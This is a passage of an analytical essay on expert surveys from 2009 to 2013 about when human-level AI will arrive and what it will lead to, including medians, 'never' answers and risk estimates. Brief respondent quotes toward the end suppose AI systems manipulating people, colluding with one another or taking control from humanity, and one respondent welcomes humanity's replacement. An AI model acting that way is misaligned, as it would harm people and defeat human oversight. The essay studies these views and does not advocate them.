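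| Group | Mean 10% date | Mean 50% date | Mean 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 2033 (60) | 2073 (144) | 2130 (202) |
| PT-AI | 2043 (81) | 2092 (166) | 2247 (515) |
| EETN | 2033 (29) | 2097 (200) | 2292 (675) |
| TOP100 | 2034 (33) | 2072 (110) | 2168 (342) |
| All | 2036 (59) | 2081 (153) | 2183 (396) |

The AGI group's mean date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2073, but its median was 2040. The form accepted any year from 2012 to 5000, so an answer could be at most 28 years below the median but almost 3,000 years above it.

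Several people in the AGI group must have named distant dates to produce the gap between the mean and the median. In a set of 72 answers, no single answer can lie more than about 8.4 standard deviations from the mean. For this group's 50% dates, that is about 1,200 years, so nobody can have given a date much after 3280. One person at that extreme would have raised the mean by about 17 years, only half of the gap.

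A handful of people could account for nearly all of the difference between the mean and the median. In an invented example, 67 people give dates with a mean of 2045 and a standard deviation of 20 years, four say 2260 and one says 3200. The five late answers raise the mean to 2073 and the standard deviation to about 144 years, both matching the published figures. The real answers were surely messier.

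The standard deviation of 144 years is therefore a poor measure of how much two members of the group typically disagreed. If the answers followed a bell curve, about two thirds would lie within 144 years of 2073, a range that begins in 1929. The quartiles Sandberg and Bostrom give for their own poll are much more informative.

Comparing only the means can also hide a difference between groups. The AGI group's median date for HLMI was ten years earlier than that of the TOP100 group of highly cited authors, but their means were almost the same, at 2073 and 2072. A few people in the AGI group named very late dates, which raised its mean.

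The Winter Intelligence report sensibly gives no means. One participant put the 90% date at the year 10,000, and with about 30 numerical answers, that answer alone would make the mean more than 250 years later.

### Answers of "never"

On the Müller–Bostrom form, respondents could tick "never" instead of choosing a year. They did so in two of the 170 responses for the 10% date, seven for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date.

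An answer of "never" at the 90% level means that the respondent's confidence in HLMI stays below 90% however long one waits, not that HLMI is impossible. Assuming that anyone who ticked "never" at one level also did so at the higher ones, of the 28 respondents who ticked it at the 90% level, two never reached 10%, five reached 10% but not 50%, and 21 reached 50% but not 90%. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue undisturbed, so their doubt was presumably about whether people can build such a machine, or would ever choose to, rather than about whether a war would prevent it.

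Müller and Bostrom reported these answers separately and left them out of the averages. The means couldn't have included them, but the medians could. The median 90% date of 2075 lies between the 71st and 72nd of the 142 responses that named a year. If the other 28 are added at the late end, the median of all 170 lies between the 85th and 86th, at the year by which about 60% of those who named a year had set their 90% date.

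The published tables don't show which year that is. It can't be earlier than 2075, and it is probably no later than 2100, a round number that many respondents must have chosen. The correction is much smaller at the other levels. Adding seven answers moves the median 50% date to between the 52nd and 53rd percentiles of the remaining 163, which would be a shift of a few years at most unless it crosses from one popular round year to the next. The survey's headline date of 2040 is therefore fairly robust. The 2075 date, by which Müller and Bostrom say experts think HLMI "very likely", is somewhat too early as a summary of all 170 responses.

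Leaving out "never" answers also affects the means. Someone who put the 90% date at 5000 would make the overall mean about 20 years later, while someone who ticked "never" would not change it, despite being more sceptical.

The tables don't break down the "never" answers by group, so the same correction isn't possible for the AGI group's 2065. The correction would presumably be smaller, since people committed to building AGI have less reason to answer "never".

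In the Winter Intelligence poll, two of the 35 participants thought human-level machine intelligence would never come, and three more put its eventual chance between 50% and 90%. So five people (14%) never reached 90% confidence that it would come, close to the 16.5% in the Müller–Bostrom survey. Sandberg and Bostrom describe their medians as those of "the remaining responses", which suggests that they also left these five out. If so, including them would move the median date for a 90% chance from 2150 to the 60th percentile of the other 30 answers, which is between 2150 and the third quartile of 2250.

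Only one respondent at AGI-11 chose "never". Wait But Why calls this striking, but respondents had to say what they believed would happen, so someone who gave AGI an 80% chance would have picked a date. The fair comparison is with the 4% in the Müller–Bostrom survey who answered "never" when asked by what year human-level AI would be 50% likely. On that comparison, outright disbelief was rare in both surveys.

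### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom report these median probabilities for superintelligence following HLMI within two and within thirty years:

| Group | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 15% | 90% |
| PT-AI | 10% | 60% |
| EETN | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 10% | 75% |

Even the AGI group thought a jump from HLMI to superintelligence within two years was unlikely. Most of them took the hard takeoff discussed at AGI-09 seriously as a possibility but did not expect it. The median AGI conference participant thought superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI was as likely as HLMI by 2065. The median highly cited author gave superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI a 50% chance.

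AGI researchers and highly cited AI professors disagreed much more about what would follow HLMI than about when it would arrive. Their dates for an even chance of HLMI were ten years apart, which is small compared with the spread within either group. Their probability estimates for what would happen in the thirty years afterwards differed by 40 percentage points.

The paper's abstract says that experts "expect that systems will move on to superintelligence in less than 30 years thereafter". That fits the AGI group's answers and the pooled median probability of 75%, but the TOP100 group gave it no better than even odds. The pooled median is higher than the median of every group except the AGI group, which supplied 42% of the responses.

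The mean probability of superintelligence across all respondents was 19% within two years and 62% within thirty, with standard deviations of 24 and 35 percentage points. Numbers picked at random between 0 and 100 would have a standard deviation of about 29, so the thirty-year answers must have bunched towards the two ends, with many people nearly certain of superintelligence and a sizeable minority giving it little chance. Some of the low answers probably came from people who, like Bishop, entered zero because they didn't believe in HLMI.

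The question also didn't repeat the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. A respondent who was sure that the technical step was feasible could therefore give a lower probability because of a possible war, or because governments might stop at HLMI on purpose.

This survey had no question about when superintelligence itself would arrive. Wait But Why estimates 2060 by guessing that the median respondent would have put the 50% point of the transition from HLMI to superintelligence at about 20 years, and adding this to 2040. The guess is reasonable, since a straight line between 10% at two years and 75% at thirty years crosses 50% after about 19. The addition is less reliable, because medians don't generally add up and both steps have long tails. HLMI may come well after 2075, and there is a 25% probability that the second step takes more than thirty years or never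 happens. The median for the two steps together should therefore be later than 2060.

Calculating a minimum is safer. Suppose someone holds the AGI group's median views and thinks the time from HLMI to superintelligence doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives. This person gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2040 and superintelligence a 90% chance within thirty years of HLMI, which implies at least a 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% chance of superintelligence by 2070. The true figure would be higher, because HLMI could also come after 2040 and lead to superintelligence quickly. For the TOP100 group, which gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2050 and superintelligence a 50% chance within thirty years of HLMI, the same calculation gives at least 25% by 2080.

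## How and by whom respondents expected it to be built

Respondents had no favourite technique for building human-level AI, but at AGI-09 a strong majority thought it would take several techniques combined. They also doubted that very large sums of money would bring it much closer. Participants in the Winter Intelligence poll expected a large organisation to build it first, though they disagreed about what kind. The AGI-11 survey had no questions on these subjects.

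### Technical routes

Baum and the two Goertzels gave AGI-09 attendees a list of methods that the first AGIs might use. It included formal neural networks, probability theory, logic that handles uncertainty, evolutionary learning, a large hand-coded store of knowledge, mathematical theory and nonlinear dynamical systems. It also included "an integrative design combining multiple paradigms", which a strong majority preferred to any narrower approach, according to AI Impacts. Goertzel and colleagues report that probability theory had the most supporters among the specific techniques, but that no technique had strong support from more than a few people. A few respondents were very confident that robotics was the right path, while the rest thought AGI probably didn't need it.

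The integrative option was broad enough to cover very different designs. Someone who wanted to join a neural network to a logic engine could choose it, and so could someone who wanted to evolve programs that consult a hand-coded encyclopedia. The result shows that most respondents thought one technique wouldn't be enough, but not which techniques they would have combined. The New Atlantis (2009), covering that year's Singularity Summit, reports that Ben Goertzel, the AGI conference's main organiser, described his own work as integrative. Some attendees had presumably come because they liked that kind of research.

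In the Winter Intelligence poll, Sandberg and Bostrom asked how similar the first human-level machine would be to a human brain. Of the 32 people who answered, eight chose a machine extremely close to biology, such as a whole brain emulation. Twelve chose one substantially inspired by biology, and 12 a completely artificial one, related to the brain as a plane is to a bird. If people had picked at random, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time.

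Sandberg and Bostrom contrast this flat result with the strong preference at AGI-09, but note that the AGI-09 list was longer. The two results are compatible, because a design that integrates several methods can imitate the brain closely, loosely or not at all.

Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute the most to HLMI and let respondents tick as many as they liked. Müller and Bostrom give these shares for all four groups together:

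| Approach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Cognitive architectures that integrate several functions | 42.0% |
| Algorithms learned from neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
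| Unlisted methods that somebody already knows | 23.7% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| Theory of algorithmic complexity | 20.7% |
| None, now or in future | 17.8% |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian networks | 2.6% |

The shares add up to about 470%, so the average respondent ticked between four and five boxes. That fits the AGI-09 result, and several people also favored combining approaches in their comments on the PT-AI website. David Weinbaum wrote that no single discipline or approach would be enough. Another respondent wanted to tick "an overlay of techniques, encompassing logic, swarms AND evolution" and didn't think "integrated cognitive architectures" meant that.

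The bottom of the table may contain mistakes. About 30 people (17.8%) said no method would ever contribute to HLMI, yet only two said its chance of existing would never reach 10%. Nearly all of the 30 must therefore have either left the date blank or named a year for a machine they thought no method could help build. The 2.6% for Bayesian networks doesn't match any whole number of people out of 170, since four would be 2.4% and five would be 2.9%. The 4.1% for robotics is also surprisingly low beside the 34.9% for embodied systems, which learn and act through a body. Some respondents may have ticked "no method" to register general doubt, or some labels may have been attached to the wrong figures.

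Whole brain emulation was the only approach on which the groups differed significantly. It was selected by 46% of the AGI group, or about 33 people, and by nobody in the TOP100 group. Emulation appeals to people who doubt that anyone will soon have a theory of intelligence, because in principle an engineer could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. It also had a following among people interested in the long-term future. One commenter complained about projections in which emulated workers work 100,000 hours a week, which is possible only if they run hundreds of times faster than people. The highly cited TOP100 respondents were mostly known for software that solves specific problems, and presumably had little reason to consider copying brains.

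Some respondents thought the list left out the most important approach. One wrote that it should have included a box for machine learning in general instead of one for neural networks. Another thought that only "automatic learning" was promising, but that it would take decades and require methods nobody yet knew. Bart Selman, an AI researcher, wrote that big data, more distributed computing, better sensors and AI techniques together seemed to be accelerating progress.

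Müller and Bostrom put this question first partly to make people think about what HLMI would involve before they gave dates. They also wanted to see whether people who favoured a particular approach expected HLMI sooner or later than others did, but found no relevant correlation. This is weak evidence that most respondents didn't work out their dates from a plan for building the machine. It is weak because people who tick four or five boxes each are hard to group by approach.

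Hiroshi Yamakawa of Fujitsu Laboratories based his timeline on how he expected HLMI to be built. He thought neuroscientists already knew the basic algorithms of more than half of the brain regions involved in high-level cognition and control, and would work out the rest between 2015 and 2019. He expected engineers to then use those algorithms to build HLMI between 2017 and 2025. Another respondent wrote that nobody seemed to know where to start and that no sound argument supported confident estimates of 20 or 30 years.

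### What $100 billion a year would change

The AGI-09 funding scenario assumed $100 billion a year, though some forms misprinted the figure as $1 billion. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on when a crash programme could succeed in producing AGI, puts the cost of the International Space Station at about $11–15 billion a year over ten years. According to AI Impacts, the extra money changed respondents' predictions by only a few years. That is a small change, given that the median 50% date for the Turing test was 31 years away.

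Many respondents thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs, which a few dedicated and capable researchers could make without much money. One wrote that AGI "requires more theoretical study than real investment". Another thought the bottleneck was tools, because researchers would build AGI with tools made from earlier tools, and even a crash project would have to wait for each generation to mature.

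Several respondents thought massive funding would slow the work down because "many scholars would focus on making money and administration". One expected such funding to make the field more corrupt and more hostile to dissent in the long term.

Many also feared that funders would choose badly. Several recommended giving modest sums to a variety of groups instead of large sums to one "Manhattan Project" with a single approach. They cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, a 1980s government programme to build a new kind of computer around logic programming, as a well-funded effort that had failed because it followed one paradigm. This objection fits the preference for integrative designs, since a project committed to one method can't combine several. It is also much weaker than the objection about theory, because someone who holds it could still think that $100 billion a year would help a lot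 if it were spread widely. Baum and colleagues describe their experts as sceptical of massive funding "especially if it is concentrated in relatively few approaches".

The Fifth Generation is weaker evidence than it looks. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* discusses a similar American failure, the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993. The paper argues that DARPA misjudged how close the field was to the point where a crash programme could succeed, but that such mistakes don't mean every later attempt will fail. On this view, the projects of the 1980s show that funding can't produce AGI before the basic ideas exist, but they don't show how much it would help afterwards.

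The AGI-09 scenario provided funding every year, so plenty of money would have been available once the ideas were ready. Respondents who barely changed their dates must therefore have thought that the remaining engineering would be fairly quick or cheap anyway, or that the funding would do enough harm to cancel out its benefits. The misprint may partly explain why the dates changed so little, since $1 billion a year is a much smaller sum. But it can't be the whole explanation, because several respondents argued explicitly against massive funding.

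Goertzel and colleagues think these doubts are "very likely sincere" because the respondents would have benefited most from the money. This is reasonable, but it depends on the money going to them. AGI researchers were a minority in their field, and the managers of a $100 billion programme might well have funded large, established laboratories instead. A respondent who worried about the oppression of dissenting views may have expected their own views to be among those oppressed.

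An anonymous respondent to the Müller–Bostrom survey called AGI the most important topic of the century and wanted "major funding" for building it and for controlling its impact.

### The expected developer

Only the Winter Intelligence poll asked who would build AGI. The AGI-09 survey asked attendees how dangerous an AGI would be if it came from an open source project, the US military or a private company.

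Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants to assume that human-level machine intelligence was possible and to divide 100% among the kinds of organisation that might develop it first. Participants gave the highest probabilities to industry, academia and the military or government, with no statistically significant differences among the three. They generally gave less to small independent groups, individuals and open source projects. With 35 respondents, the poll could have missed a moderate preference for industry, for example, but it suggests that participants expected a large organisation to develop it first.

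The categories of developer overlap. One participant pointed out that military AI draws on industry and academia, and Sandberg and Bostrom add that a government would presumably quickly take over a breakthrough that looked strategically important. A respondent who expected a university team to make the discovery and an army to build the machine could have assigned the probability to either category. Under "other", people suggested the finance industry and a narrow AI project that produced human-level intelligence by accident.

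This expectation seems to conflict with the AGI-09 view that a few dedicated researchers would make the crucial breakthroughs, but both could be right if a small team had the idea and a large organisation turned it into a working machine. Robert Wenzel, who attended the 2012 AGI conference, had seen many teams try to create AGI since the 1990s without significant progress, and he thought an outsider would do it, more or less by accident.

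### Milestones that would put human-level AI within five years

Of the 24 people who answered the Winter Intelligence question about a five-year milestone, two said they had none that they were confident enough about. Eight mentioned some form of brain emulation, and most of them had an animal in mind. One person specified a monkey emulation "without legal regulation in place", apparently thinking that laws could delay the human version.

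How much warning an animal brain emulation would give of a human one depends on the animal. A human brain has roughly a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain. If the required computing power grows in proportion and the power available for a given price doubles every 18 months, the step from mouse to human takes ten doublings, or 15 years. A human brain has only about 13 times as many neurons as a macaque brain, so that step takes between five and six years. A monkey emulation is therefore a plausible five-year warning, while a mouse emulation would give a much longer one unless somebody spent far more money on the next machine.

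Other respondents named machines that could help with the remaining research. One chose a human-level AI researcher, another chose artificial computer scientists that developed very useful new algorithms, and a third included AI mathematicians as good as the best humans. These milestones don't depend on the machine resembling a brain, because a system that can do AI research could work out the remaining steps itself. However, a machine that matches human AI researchers would already have much of the ability expected of AGI, so reaching that milestone might give little warning of AGI's arrival.

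Participants' answers varied so much that no single event would have convinced most of them that human-level AI was close. Two answers mentioned a machine with the intelligence of a toddler. One person wanted agreement that scientists understood the brain's core algorithms, and another would have accepted a machine that could pick out particular chairs or students from an undifferentiated set.

### The route that companies took

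*Pathways to AGI*, by Fletcher and Khan (2026), traces the main routes to AGI through large language models, which are neural networks trained on text, and three private companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. About 40% of respondents to the Müller–Bostrom survey chose neural networks, and slightly fewer chose faster hardware and large datasets, which these models also depend on. Industry was one of the three front-runners in the Winter Intelligence poll. The companies didn't emulate a brain or progress from mice to monkeys. They also attracted nearly as much money as the AGI-09 scenario had imagined. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) reports that OpenAI alone raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, explicitly to fund AGI research. AGI-09 respondents had warned against such concentrated spending, but their fear that it would slow the field is hard to reconcile with what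 happened. Their claim that theory was the bottleneck in 2009 holds up better, because most of the money arrived after researchers had found a method that improved with more computing power.

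## Whether respondents expected good or bad outcomes

About 85% of AGI-11 respondents said AGI would be a net positive for humanity, while participants in the 2012 conferences gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 24%. These results are compatible, because a person can expect AGI to be good on balance and still think that there is a substantial chance of disaster.

### Risk by developer at AGI-09

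Baum and the two Goertzels asked only about harm. According to AI Impacts, they asked each attendee for the probability of a "strongly negative-to-humanity" outcome in each of three scenarios, in which the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from an open source project, the US military or a private for-profit company.

Goertzel and colleagues wrote that the answers "diverged wildly". Four of the 21 gave more than 60% in all three cases. That is striking from people at a conference on building AGI, especially since one of its organisers would see their names on the forms. The other 17 gave 60% or less in at least one case, but some of them may still have been very worried. For example, the 17 would include someone who answered 90% for the military, 80% for a company and 55% for an open source project.

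Only four attendees gave the same figure for all three developers. The rest thought it mattered who built the machine, though they disagreed about which developer was most dangerous.

The three answers can't be combined into one overall risk, because attendees didn't say how likely each developer was to succeed first. A respondent might put the risk at 20% if an open source project succeeds first, 80% if the US military does, and 50% if a company does. If she thinks their chances of being first are 10%, 30% and 60%, her overall risk is 2% + 24% + 30% = 56%. If she thinks the chances are 50%, 10% and 40%, it is 38%. The list of developers also left out universities, where about half of the respondents worked or studied, and every military except the American one.

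In their comments, several attendees worried more that AGI would do something even its owners didn't want, and others that people would use it for bad aims. An attendee with either worry could have given the same figure for every developer or different ones. Someone who feared the machine itself might give different figures because who builds a machine can affect how it behaves. The roboticist Tijn van der Zant made this point in a comment on the Müller–Bostrom questionnaire, which the PT-AI website reproduces. He thought that HLMI from military applications would be much less likely to benefit humanity, while HLMI from household robots would want to assist people. Bill Hibbard, another respondent to that survey, was more worried about the owners. He thought the main problem was that AI would let a small group of people dominate everyone else, not that it would wipe out humanity. Someone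 with that fear might well give the same figure for all three developers if they expected any owner to abuse the power.

The form had no matching question about benefits, so a 30% chance of harm left 70% for everything from a slight improvement to paradise. The comments suggest that some attendees had high hopes. One imagined societies treating AGI as mankind's greatest invention, with great wealth, better health and "a long and pleasant retirement for everyone". Another predicted that within thirty years computers would probably be able to do the work of doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers for "pennies an hour", and that AGI would probably eliminate almost all decently paying jobs. Both could be describing the same economy, which could bring a pleasant retirement or mass poverty depending on who receives the wealth. Goertzel and colleagues call the loss of jobs disruptive but "not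 necessarily bad". They also conclude from the comments that hope for a good outcome is a core motive for much AGI research.

### Hope and fear in the same people

In the Winter Intelligence poll, Sandberg and Bostrom asked about the "ultimate consequences" of creating machine intelligence at the human level and beyond. Participants gave a probability for each of five outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad, which the form also labelled "existential catastrophe".

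Participants gave more weight to the two extremes than to the outcomes in between. Sandberg and Bostrom report that many individuals gave strong weight to both extremes, so the pattern was not just the result of a split between optimists and pessimists.

Averages alone can't show whether respondents disagree with one another or are each unsure. If five people in a group of ten give 80% to extremely good and nothing to extremely bad, and the other five do the reverse, the average for each extreme is 40%. The averages are the same if all ten people are unsure and give 40% to each extreme. Sandberg and Bostrom could tell the difference because they had the individual forms. They also reported "great disagreement" among participants about the consequences.

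One person can reasonably give weight to both extremes. Someone who thinks machines will become far more capable than people may expect them to change human life enormously, without knowing whether for better or worse. The middle outcomes would require such machines to make only a modest difference. One participant thought both extremes might come true together, with great benefits and an extraordinary need for control. The form could not record this view because it treated the outcomes as alternatives.

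Sandberg and Bostrom also measured correlations between answers to different questions, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. The strongest was 0.8, between the 10% date and the probability of a neutral outcome, so respondents who thought human-level AI was unlikely to come soon also tended to think its outcome was more likely to be neutral. They may have thought slow progress would give society time to adapt, or they may have been sceptical about the whole subject, which would explain both answers.

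The surveyors tested for correlations among 17 variables, which they say gives 120 pairs (the correct number is 136). At the usual threshold, about six pairs would look significant by chance, so the surveyors applied the Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of pairs grows. With about 30 respondents, a correlation had to be roughly 0.6 to pass, and only three did.

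But even with this correction, a few unusual respondents could have produced the result. Three quarters of the 10% dates were 2030 or earlier, while the latest was 2080. In a hypothetical example, 28 participants give 10% dates around 2027, with a standard deviation of six years, and unrelated probabilities of a neutral outcome around 15%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If two more participants answer 2080 and 90%, the correlation for all 30 is about 0.8. The published result could therefore reflect a general tendency or the opinions of two people.

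The other two correlations need the same caution. Participants who gave open source projects a better chance of being first also gave more weight to an extremely good outcome (0.64). But they gave their views on the developer and the outcome separately, so this correlation doesn't answer the AGI-09 question about developers. Someone could have expected an extremely good outcome whichever developer came first. The third correlation, 0.66, was between "other" developers and a neutral outcome. Since "other" ranged from the finance industry to one participant's "environmental bacterial", it is hard to know what this correlation means.

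### A true-or-false question at AGI-11

Barrat and Goertzel asked AGI-11 participants whether it was true or false that AGI, by each person's own definition, would be "a net positive event for humankind". Mills reports that about 85% chose "true", which is 51 of the 60 respondents.

People with very different opinions had to give the same answer. A respondent who was 99% sure of a good outcome would choose "true", and so might one who gave 51% to a good outcome and 49% to human extinction. Someone who expected AGI to make no difference overall would have to choose "false", because no difference isn't a net positive, so the nine or so people who answered "false" didn't necessarily expect harm.

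A respondent with the average views of the AGI group in the Müller–Bostrom survey, adjusted slightly to total 100%, would give a 28% chance to an extremely good outcome, 25% to a good one, 11% to a neutral one, 12% to a bad one and 24% to an existential catastrophe. She would think AGI will probably be good for humanity, since the two good outcomes total 53% and the two bad ones 36%. If she took the AGI-11 statement as a prediction of what will probably happen, she would answer "true" despite giving existential catastrophe a 24% chance.

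Her answer could change if she took "net positive" to mean that the possible benefits outweigh the possible harms. Suppose she scores an extremely good outcome as +10, a good one as +1, a neutral one as 0, a bad one as −1 and a catastrophe as −10. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results gives 2.8 + 0.25 − 0.12 − 2.4 = 0.53, which is slightly above zero, so she still answers "true". But if she thinks losing the whole human future is twice as bad as an extremely good outcome is good, she scores catastrophe as −20. The total is then −1.87, and she answers "false" even though her forecasts are the same.

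The 85% from August 2011 is a share of people, while the 53% from December 2012 is an average probability, so comparing them directly does not show that optimism fell sharply between the two surveys. If all 60 people at AGI-11 had thought a good outcome was 53% likely and had taken the statement as a prediction, all of them would have answered "true".

The AGI-11 result also fits the AGI-09 result fairly well. The four AGI-09 attendees who put the probability of harm above 60% in every case would presumably have answered "false" to the AGI-11 question. They made up 19% of respondents, compared with about 15% who answered "false" at AGI-11, but the groups are too small for that difference to be meaningful.

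### Averages for the four Müller–Bostrom groups

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes for HLMI's "overall impact on humanity, in the long run". The Winter Intelligence poll had used the same outcomes, and later surveys of machine-learning researchers reused them.

Müller and Bostrom published the average probability for each outcome. The two "sum" columns in this table are totals of their figures. The five outcomes don't always add up to 100% because of rounding.

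| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | Sum of good outcomes | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | Sum of bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 17% | 24% | 41% | 23% | 17% | 18% | 35% |
| AGI | 28% | 25% | 53% | 12% | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| EETN | 31% | 30% | 61% | 20% | 13% | 6% | 19% |
| TOP100 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 19% | 13% | 8% | 21% |
| All | 24% | 28% | 52% | 17% | 13% | 18% | 31% |

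The AGI group stood out for expecting extreme outcomes, giving the two extremes a combined 52%, compared with 28% for the TOP100 group. Its average for catastrophe was three times the TOP100 group's, but its average for an extremely good outcome was also higher, at 28% against 20%, so it was not simply more pessimistic. The TOP100 group considered a moderately good outcome most likely, at 40%.

Müller and Bostrom see a notable difference between the "theoretical" groups, PT-AI and AGI, and the "technical" ones, EETN and TOP100. The groups did divide this way on bad outcomes, to which PT-AI gave 35%, AGI 36%, and EETN and TOP100 about 20%, but not on the extremely good outcome, where AGI (28%) was close to EETN (31%) and PT-AI (17%) was close to TOP100 (20%). "Theoretical" is also an odd label for the AGI group, because most of its participants did technical work.

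A more plausible explanation for some of the difference is that the AGI group was much more confident that superintelligence would follow HLMI within thirty years (a median of 90%, against 50% for the TOP100 group). If only superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, and it would come within those thirty years or not at all, the AGI group's 24% would imply a 27% chance of catastrophe given superintelligence, and the TOP100 group's 8% would imply 16%. The ratio between the groups' estimates would then fall from three to less than two. The calculation is rough because it combines averages with medians, but it suggests that the groups disagreed both about how capable the machines would become and about how dangerous very capable machines would be.

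### How the average can mislead

The AGI group's average of 24% may not be close to what a typical member believed. The average would be about 24% if 17 of the 72 respondents had been certain of catastrophe and the other 55 had given it no chance. It would also be 24% if 48 people had said 10% and 24 had said 52%, though the median would then be only 10%.

The last of these three examples is probably the most realistic. When most people give a low probability, a minority with high ones can raise the average a good deal, just as a few very late dates raised the average arrival date. Even a low average can be raised this way. The TOP100 group's average of 8% could come from 26 people who answered 3% and three who answered 50%. Müller and Bostrom give no standard deviations or medians for the outcomes, so their table doesn't show how divided the groups were. It also doesn't show whether individual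 members of the AGI group gave weight to both extremes, as many Winter Intelligence participants did, or whether some members expected good outcomes and others bad ones.

Müller and Bostrom used averages for the five outcomes, although they used medians for the probabilities of superintelligence. An advantage of averages here is that they add up to 100%, while medians need not. If three respondents each put 100% on a different outcome, the median for each outcome would be zero.

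Someone with no opinion about the risk who trusted all 72 respondents equally could reasonably adopt their average estimate of 24%. But she couldn't conclude from that average that most of them thought the risk was about that high.

### The "one in three" figure

Müller and Bostrom write in their abstract that experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad development at "about one in three". This figure is the sum of the pooled averages for "on balance bad" (13%) and "extremely bad" (18%), or 31%. Only the 18% refers to existential catastrophe, so the survey does not show that experts saw a one-in-three chance of human extinction.

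"On balance bad" could cover many harms less severe than extinction. One anonymous respondent thought that HLMI might make its few owners "super rich" and leave most people with very little. The same person thought that sharing the benefits more equally could make the outcome more positive, at least materially, but that the lack of meaningful work might still cause problems. Such inequality would be a serious failure, but people could recover from it.

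The abstract also leaves out the good outcomes, which together received 52% in the same question. A reader who sees only the 31% for bad outcomes gets a gloomier impression than the respondents gave. In the paper itself, Müller and Bostrom argue that superintelligence is "quite possibly bad for humanity" and that this is reason enough to study its impact. This explains why they highlighted the 31%, but their argument holds even if good outcomes are more likely, since even a small chance of losing everything could justify the research.

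The paper also links the figure to superintelligence more closely than the question did. In the abstract, "this development" follows a sentence about systems moving on to superintelligence, and the results appear in the paper under the heading "The impact of superintelligence". Respondents only had to assume that HLMI would exist, so a respondent who thought that machines would never go much beyond the human level would have been judging the impact of HLMI alone.

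Respondents answered on the assumption that HLMI would exist, whether or not they believed it would. Someone who thought HLMI had a 10% chance of ever existing, and a 24% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did, would put the overall chance of such a catastrophe at 2.4%. The assumption made less difference for the AGI group, most of whom thought HLMI was very likely to arrive.

The pooled 31% for the two bad outcomes is close to the PT-AI and AGI groups' 35% and 36% and well above the other two groups' figures, partly because the AGI group supplied so many of the responses. The results page on the PT-AI website gives pooled averages of 26%, 30%, 20%, 15% and 19%, which add up to 110%. This could happen if someone calculated each average only from the people who entered a number for that outcome, instead of counting blanks as zero. Scaling the averages down to total 100% gives about 31%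 for the two bad outcomes, so the discrepancy doesn't affect that figure.

### Why some respondents saw little danger

The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich was one of several respondents to the Müller–Bostrom survey who explained in their comments why they weren't very worried. He saw no obvious incentive to build HLMI with broad power to act on its own. He could imagine machines that combined all the world's information to advise people but had extremely limited permission to do anything themselves. The main danger would then be that they acted by manipulating people, but he doubted this would happen because he thought it would require several machines with different owners to collude. His argument depends heavily on the market, since companies would have a reason to remove the limits if customers wanted machines that could act for them.

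Knud Thomsen rated the risks as comparable to those of other great technologies such as nuclear power. He wrote that people have so far avoided a major atomic war partly because it would harm the winner too. He expected a superintelligent agent to reason the same way and to avoid destroying "its very origin, basis and effective reality". This argument is good while the machine needs people to keep it running, but much weaker once the machine can maintain itself. It also doesn't rule out a machine that keeps people alive but takes control away from them.

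Stephen Muggleton, another AI researcher, thought that sales of books and films largely drove the fear of AI. He added that humanity faces many other long-term threats to its existence, which "require all the intelligence we can engineer". If he is right, HLMI could lower the total risk to humanity even if it carries some risk of its own.

The questionnaire didn't specify whether respondents should judge outcomes against a world without HLMI. Richard Sutton complained that the outcome question neglected "compared to what". Suppose a respondent thinks humanity has a 20% chance of destroying itself without HLMI and a 15% chance with it, including the danger from the machines. She could enter 15% under "extremely bad", because that is the chance of catastrophe with HLMI, or much less, because she thinks HLMI makes the world safer.

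Sutton also objected to the assumption of a single "impact on humanity", since people disagree about what is good and bad. In the comments, for example, David Davenport thought it more likely than not that superior machines would replace humanity, if it didn't wipe itself out first. He called this "probably a good thing", an evolutionary step like the one from Neanderthals to *Homo sapiens*, though most readers would consider it a clear example of existential catastrophe.

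## What respondents were asked about safety research

The surveyors asked only the AGI-09 respondents how to make advanced AI safe. The other three questionnaires had no question about safety research, but Müller and Bostrom ended their paper by calling for research into the risks of superintelligence.

### The question at AGI-09

Goertzel and colleagues write that they finished by asking attendees what would make human-level AGIs "as safe and useful as possible" for the people living alongside them. The question assumed that people could make AGIs safer, and it didn't cover how much effort safety deserved. It also combined safety with usefulness, and the two can conflict. A machine that refuses every doubtful request is safer but less useful. An attendee could also have addressed only usefulness, for example by recommending a better speech interface.

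Goertzel and colleagues report no answers to this question in their magazine account. In the abstract of the journal article, Baum and colleagues list findings on dates, milestones, techniques and funding, but none on safety. The 21 respondents' explanations of how they would keep an AGI safe might well have been more informative than the dates they predicted.

The surveyors also asked what kind of technical work should have priority, but the options they mention were all ways of building an AGI. Their funding scenario likewise provided $100 billion a year for AGI research and development, and respondents had no obvious place to say that some of it should go to safety.

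Sandberg and Bostrom asked eight questions in Oxford, none of them about safety research. Barrat and Goertzel asked AGI-11 participants only when AGI would arrive and whether it would be a net positive. Müller and Bostrom asked four main questions, on approaches, dates, superintelligence and outcomes. They kept the form short so that more people would respond, and they chose questions that would allow comparison with earlier surveys. These aims explain the omission of safety research fairly well, since the earlier surveys had not asked about it. Respondents could still raise the subject in the comment box, where one asked for major funding to control AGI's impact.

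### From risk estimates to research

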